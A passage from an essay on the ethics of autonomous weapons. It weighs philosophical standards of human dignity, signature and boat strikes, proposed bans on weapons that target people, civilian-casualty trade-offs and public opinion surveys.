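| The attack responds to his choice to fight (the Kantian argument) | Passes | Passes, if the software goes by what he has done | Passes, if only fighters fit the profile | Fails, unless it is enough that only fighters use the track |
| The attack tells fighters from civilians (Leonard Kahn) | Passes, if the video is good enough | Passes, if the software is accurate | Passes, if the drone is accurate | Fails |
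| The killing is not left to something that cannot have duties (Skerker and colleagues) | Passes | Passes | Passes with a simple drone, fails with a sophisticated one | Passes, because a mine is only a tool |
| The weapon does not express contempt (Sparrow) | Passes | Probably passes | Fails, if people see killing by robot as extermination | Depends on how people see mines |
| Somebody can see a reason to spare him and act on it (the freedom to refrain) | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |

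One of these standards requires that somebody judge this man, and another requires that somebody be able to see a reason to spare him. The drone fails both, however it works and whatever people think of it, and so do the mine and the 20-second approval. All four cases can pass a standard that only requires a person to decide at some stage. The Kantian standard and Kahn's separate the cases by how well the attack distinguishes fighters from other people, so a drone that does this well passes and a mine generally fails.

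Many people who object to autonomous weapons would like a standard that condemns a drone killing on its own but accepts the killing if an operator approves it. Only Skerker and colleagues' standard and Sparrow's come close. Skerker and colleagues' standard depends on what does the killing, while Sparrow's depends on what people take the weapon to mean. Neither requires the operator to give any thought to the man being targeted.

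A defender could say that even a hurried human decision has some value. It does make somebody answerable, which is worth having, but this is different from respecting the dignity of the person killed. If a judge signed 200 death warrants in an afternoon without opening the files, it would be odd to tell one of the prisoners that this respected his dignity and that a signing machine would not have.

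Accepting a strict standard and its consequences is more consistent. The approval case then fails as it stands, but an army could fix it by giving the operator live video and enough time to judge the man. It could not fix the delegated case in the same way, because a drone that waited for such a judgement would no longer be choosing its own targets. A drawback of this position is that it also condemns shelling a trench full of soldiers whom nobody has seen.

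### Strikes on unidentified people

The direct case passes the strict standards because the operator looks at the man and judges him. Drone crews do not always do that. In a "signature strike", a crew attacks unidentified people because their behaviour over several days fits a pattern. According to *What’s Wrong with “Signature Strikes”?*, the pattern might be carrying weapons at a place terrorists often visit, or talking to known terrorists.

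In a signature strike, people apply a target profile by hand. Article 36 points out that people intervene before and during every such strike, so nobody can object that a machine made the decision. Yet those killed may have been targeted only because they matched a description. In 2012 a drone in Yemen killed a man called Salem days after he had preached against al-Qaeda. E-International Relations' *Death by Data* tells the story through his brother-in-law, Faisal bin Ali Jaber, and describes the attack as a likely signature strike.

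Some patterns are worse grounds for attack than others. *Sex and Drone Strikes* (2014), by Reaching Critical Will and Article 36, found indications that the United States treated being an adult man as a sign of being a militant, though secrecy made it hard to know what standard the drone crews applied. If a man carries a rifle to a militants' camp, the attacker can at least claim to be responding to his choice. Nobody chooses to be a man of fighting age in that way. Article 36 also argues that picking people out by characteristics they cannot easily change is especially hard to justify. These objections apply whether an analyst or a drone matches people to the pattern.

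American attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific are a more recent example. In the nearly 11 months from 2 September 2025, senior officials posted 63 videos of attacks that killed 221 people, according to *Killing Spree* (Walsh, 2026). The administration says the boats carry drug traffickers who belong to groups it has designated as terrorist. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of Congress who attended a Pentagon briefing, told The Intercept (2025) that officials said they "do not need to positively identify individuals on the vessels" and need only show a connection to a designated group or an affiliate.

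These victims differ from the fighter on the track. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Operations in the Caribbean, Pacific* (2025) argues that human rights law, not the law of war, governs the strikes, and that the government has not shown that anyone on board was doing anything that could justify lethal force. If so, the killings are wrong for reasons unrelated to how the Americans chose their targets. But the killings still show that people can control an attack while being indifferent to whom they are attacking.

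### Systematic killing by people

Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, place autonomous weapons in a longer history of what they call systematic killing. They object to killing in which classification, calculation and efficiency come to override everything else, but not to all organisation in war, since uniforms and legal rules are systems too. They argue that such killing degrades the people killed, because a fixed category hides the differences that might have saved them, and degrades the killers, who stop making moral choices.

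Human involvement has not always secured dignity in wars without autonomous weapons. During the Second Boer War, the British organised sweeps like a sporting shoot and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead, and soldiers treated anyone in a conical hat or loose local clothing as a possible enemy. An intelligence source said that, to the special forces who hunted them with drones, targets "have no dignity." The source added that each was just a "selector" to an analyst, and that after a while nobody used his name.

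Renic and Schwarz use three processes, described by the psychologist Herbert Kelman in 1973, to explain how ordinary people come to take part. Authorisation lets people leave the moral question to a superior. Routine turns the work into a series of small technical tasks, so the question has fewer chances to come up. Dehumanisation leads people to stop applying moral rules to the victims. Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to strengthen all three, with the computer taking the place of the superior whom nobody questions.

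People did all of the killing in Renic and Schwarz's history, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that adding a person secures dignity. They accept that the fault is not specific to one technology, but reply that people can understand whom they are killing and when to stop, even if they often fail to, whereas machines lack that capacity. This is a good reason to prefer a system that contains people, since people can change. Barack Obama said that he had to reform the drone programme from within and remind those involved that "this isn't target practice". But if an analyst could have thought of a target as a person and never did, it is hard to see how the man killed received more respect than the drone's victim.

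Renic and Schwarz's evidence has limits. They chose notorious episodes, and say themselves that autonomous weapons are not morally close to the worst of them. They also acknowledge that many drone operators describe their work as intimate and distressing, and suggest that the dehumanisation occurred mainly in policy. That fits the approval case, where the operator might see the man as a person if the procedure allowed it. Part of their objection about dignity is that software cannot recognise everything that determines whether someone is a legitimate target. This objection applies to people whom the software misjudges, but not to the fighter, whom it identifies correctly.

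### Where responsibility and dignity part

An army can secure much of what people want from responsibility before it launches a drone, by testing it, choosing the area and hour carefully, and keeping records. But none of these steps involves anyone making a judgement about the particular fighter the drone attacks.

The measures under discussion in Geneva are mostly of this kind. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement of 1 September, Bonnie Docherty listed the elements of human control that she wanted states to keep in the draft text: a responsible chain of command, limits on such things as time, area, type of target and number of engagements, a rule that only people may change the mission's parameters, and a way to deactivate the weapon. A commander could meet all these requirements without anyone having considered the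 man on the track.

The boat strikes combine responsibility and disregard even more plainly. The officials who post the videos do not hide who gave the orders, so it is clear who should answer for the deaths, even if no court ever makes them. But the same government says it does not need to know whom it is killing. Careful individual judgement can also occur where no one can be held responsible. Suppose an operator in a secret unit watches the fighter for an hour, thinks hard about whether to spare him, and then fires. The operator has fully considered the fighter as an individual, but if the unit keeps no record, no inquiry will ever find the operator.

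An army sometimes has to choose between responsibility and dignity. Suppose it has 100 hours of skilled staff time. It could spend ten minutes reviewing each of the 600 men its software has nominated as targets, or spend all 100 hours testing what the software mistakes for a rifle. Testing may protect more farmers from being wrongly targeted, and the commander could not then claim ignorance of the software's errors. But if dignity requires an individual judgement of each fighter, only the reviews provide it.

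Adding an operator for the sake of dignity can make responsibility less clear. Without an operator, the commander is clearly the person to question about a death. If the army adds someone who approves each target in 20 seconds, the commander can blame the operator and the operator can blame the software, which makes an inquiry harder. A review that brief also does almost nothing for the targeted person's dignity.

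On one reading of Sparrow, respecting an enemy only requires that somebody accept responsibility for the decision to kill him. If so, the conflict disappears. But the officer who laid the mine could then meet both goals too, and many defenders of dignity would find that standard too low.

### Banning weapons that target people

A different approach is to forbid autonomous weapons from targeting people at all. In August 2026 the ICRC proposed prohibiting those "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", along with any whose target profile otherwise represents people. It also wanted to limit the remaining autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships. In January Human Rights Watch asked for a ban on targeting people, citing biased algorithms and the loss of human dignity, and for a separate ban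 on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control. By September it was willing to leave the ban on targeting people to later negotiations.

The ban's advantage for dignity is that nobody has to measure how much control is enough. The drone in the delegated case would be illegal because its profile describes a person, however long the commander thought about the mission. An inspector who could examine the profile would not need to know what anyone was thinking. The ban would also treat the drone and the mine consistently, since its wording resembles that of the treaty against anti-personnel mines. Article 36 cites other precedents for rules that protect people but not objects, including the bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers.

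States could support the ban without agreeing about dignity, even if they think an accurate drone does not wrong the fighter it targets. The ICRC gave practical reasons for the ban in August. It cited the danger to wounded and surrendering soldiers and feared that such weapons would spread to police forces, criminals and terrorists.

But the ban on targeting people would still let autonomous weapons kill people inside vehicles. Suppose the fighter gets into a military truck with three others, and a drone with a target profile for that kind of truck destroys it. All four die without anyone having considered them, yet under the ban the drone has attacked only an object. The same problem arises with a tank, which is a military objective by nature and has a crew. Article 36 raises this problem and concludes that a ban on targeting people is not sufficient. Someone who thinks the four men's dignity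 matters as much as that of a man on foot has to explain why the ban doesn't protect them inside the truck. The ICRC's explanation concerns accuracy rather than dignity, since it says that machines can identify military vehicles with less risk of hitting civilians.

The ban also would not cover software that only nominates people for an operator to approve, even if he approves every name. It would not affect signature strikes or the attacks on boats. It would do little to ensure that someone is responsible when a weapon that targets vehicles destroys a farmer's tractor, and somebody would still have to decide how much control that weapon's users need. This is why Human Rights Watch's request for two prohibitions makes sense.

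An army might clear civilians out of an area and then let its drones attack anyone who remained. Article 36 warns that this could reverse the burden of proof. In cases of doubt, the law presumes that a person is a civilian, but anyone found inside the zone might have to show that he is not a target. A farmer who stayed to feed his animals, for example, would have almost no way to show a drone that he is a civilian.

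### Twenty civilians or fifteen

Banning autonomous weapons could lead to more deaths if they ever became more accurate than soldiers. In a hypothetical case, an army with a just cause must take a town. Its human crews would judge each person they attacked, but would kill 20 civilians by mistake. Autonomous weapons would kill 15. Either way, 285 enemy fighters would die, all of them lawful targets. The case assumes for now that the army knows these numbers and has no third option.

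If respect for dignity is a strict duty, the army must send the crews. On this view, it may not wrong 285 fighters and 15 civilians to save five other people, just as it may not torture one prisoner to save two hostages. The five extra deaths would be terrible but accidental, whereas the disrespect would be part of the method the army chose. This position becomes harder to hold as the numbers grow. If the crews would kill 2,000 civilians and the weapons 15, most people would abandon the duty, and they would then have to say how many extra deaths justify doing so.

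A strict duty may also conflict with existing law. An army that had more accurate weapons but chose not to use them out of respect for the enemy might violate the rule of precautions, unless a treaty had already banned the weapons.

Weighing the claims against each other means deciding how bad it is to be killed without human judgement when one would have died anyway. The autonomous weapons would kill 300 people in that way and save five. If each such death adds a wrong equal to a fraction *w* of a lost life, the weapons are the better choice when 300*w* is less than 5, or *w* is less than 1/60. With only 35 fighters in the town, the weapons would kill 50 people, and the limit would rise to 1/10. So the more enemy soldiers an army expects to kill, the stronger the case from dignity against using the weapons.

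Many philosophers object to adding up small complaints until they outweigh a life, and would instead compare people one at a time. A civilian who would die only if the army sent the crews has a life at stake in that choice, while for a fighter who would die either way, the choice affects only how he dies. By this comparison, the civilian's complaint is stronger however many fighters there are, so the army should use the weapons.

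Another method is to ask what the people at risk would choose beforehand. If 10,000 civilians live in the town, each faces a risk of 1 in 500 with the crews and about 1 in 667 with the weapons, a difference of 1 in 2,000. Civilians who think only of their own safety would choose the weapons. The fighters would probably choose the crews, because the weapons do not make them safer and remove the small chance that somebody spares them. People who did not know which group they would belong to would face the same ratio as before, 60 deaths without human judgement for every life saved, but they could decide for themselves how much the difference mattered.

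A Kantian may answer that dignity cannot be traded for anything else. But people who accept the possibility of being killed by a machine in return for a lower risk of death have not obviously traded away their dignity, any more than patients do when they prefer a machine's diagnosis because it is more often right. A more serious weakness is that armies do not ask people whether they accept this exchange. A commander who says that the townspeople would have agreed is guessing, and has an interest in guessing that they would.

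If human crews would cause 20 deaths and autonomous weapons 15, the case for the weapons looks better unless somebody can establish the strict duty, and the dispute over artillery suggests that would be difficult. But the example leaves out most of the uncertainty an army would face. Five deaths is a small difference to predict, and one undiscovered flaw in the software could reverse it. Better video may also bring the deaths from crews' mistakes down to 15, in which case the army would not have to choose between human involvement and fewer deaths.

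### What the public objects to

In December 2020, the polling company Ipsos surveyed nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports that 62% opposed the use of autonomous weapons, 21% supported it and 17% were unsure. According to Stop Killer Robots, 66% of the opponents said that such weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", 53% said they would be unaccountable, and 42% said they might malfunction.

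These answers suggest that principle matters more to people than accuracy, but it is easy to agree with a principle when doing so requires no sacrifice. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, Horowitz (2016) warned that such surveys mix opinions about autonomy with opinions about weapons in general, and that many people have not formed a view. In his own experiment, opposition was much lower when the weapons were more useful than the alternatives. The political scientist Charli Carpenter had found in 2013 that most Americans, including most military personnel, were opposed. In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), she disputed Horowitz's use of the new data.

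In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) tested whether people still object to autonomous weapons when those weapons are more accurate. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-backed force about to attack a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. Participants chose between a drone with a remote pilot and one that selected its own targets. When they read nothing about errors, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. Being told that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents roughly doubled the odds of choosing it, which implies support of about 13%. When the piloted drone carried a modestly higher risk of this mistake, the odds rose another tenfold, which implies support of about 61%.

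A much larger gap in accuracy made no significant further difference, so a sizeable minority preferred the human pilot even though he would kill more civilians. Their preference is the study's best evidence for an objection that better technology cannot answer. For most of the others, fear of mistakes seems to have mattered a lot. A separate group of 300 people, who read nothing about error rates, guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its targets about 55% of the time and the piloted drone about 37%.

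Responsibility had less influence than the Ipsos answers suggest. Participants who read that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths were not significantly more willing to use the autonomous drone. In a separate survey of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for civilians killed by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than others to support its use.

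The results on dignity are mixed. A month after the main experiment, 836 of the participants answered questions about the dignity of terrorists, whether only humans should kill humans, and an imaginary machine for executing prisoners. Those more concerned about dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but many people set that concern aside once the piloted drone was even modestly more likely to hit civilians. In the survey of 1,037 people, 41% said it was less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a human pilot to, while 71% saw no difference in dignity.

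The 71% who saw no difference could include people who think both drones violate dignity and people who think neither does. People may also have the idea of dignity in mind without using the word. One participant wrote that if a drone is killing people, "it needs to be done by human hands", which is close to what Heyns argued.

The findings about accuracy also hold outside the United States. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka later ran an experiment with Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about errors affected opinion similarly in all four countries. Support for using the weapons was higher in China, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

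The largest recent study, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, May 2026), covered military AI more broadly. Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six uses were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was rated lowest in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom (3.89). People who rejected lethal autonomy on principle were less favourable to this system (standardised association −0.17), but their views of military AI overall were barely different (−0.02). The belief that AI benefits society was much more strongly associated with people's views, even of the lethal system (0.74).

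This is weaker evidence about dignity than it first appears, because the question described a defence system and "enemy units", which respondents could have taken to mean tanks. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an attacking weapon would provoke more opposition on principle.

Other research suggests that people judge weapons by more than their results. Herzog (2026), in *Too Brutal for War*, showed Americans hypothetical strikes whose details varied at random. Expected civilian deaths influenced their judgments most, but the type of weapon still mattered when casualties and effectiveness were the same. A ban on autonomous weapons could therefore keep public support even if the weapons became accurate, especially if people came to see them as they see other banned weapons.

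Surveys can't settle whether a killing violates someone's dignity, because most people could be wrong about it, as most people in many societies once were about slavery. Public opinion is directly relevant to Sparrow's argument that sending a robot expresses contempt, because what an act expresses depends on what people take it to mean. Opinion is also somewhat relevant to the Martens clause, which appeals to public conscience. But a preference in an imaginary battle is not the same as conscience, since people might choose the more accurate drone and still think it was the lesser of two wrongs.

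For a choice made in advance, the opinions of people who might be killed would matter most. But Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked Americans about a strike on a village in Nigeria, and Jungherr and colleagues did not survey anyone in an active war zone.
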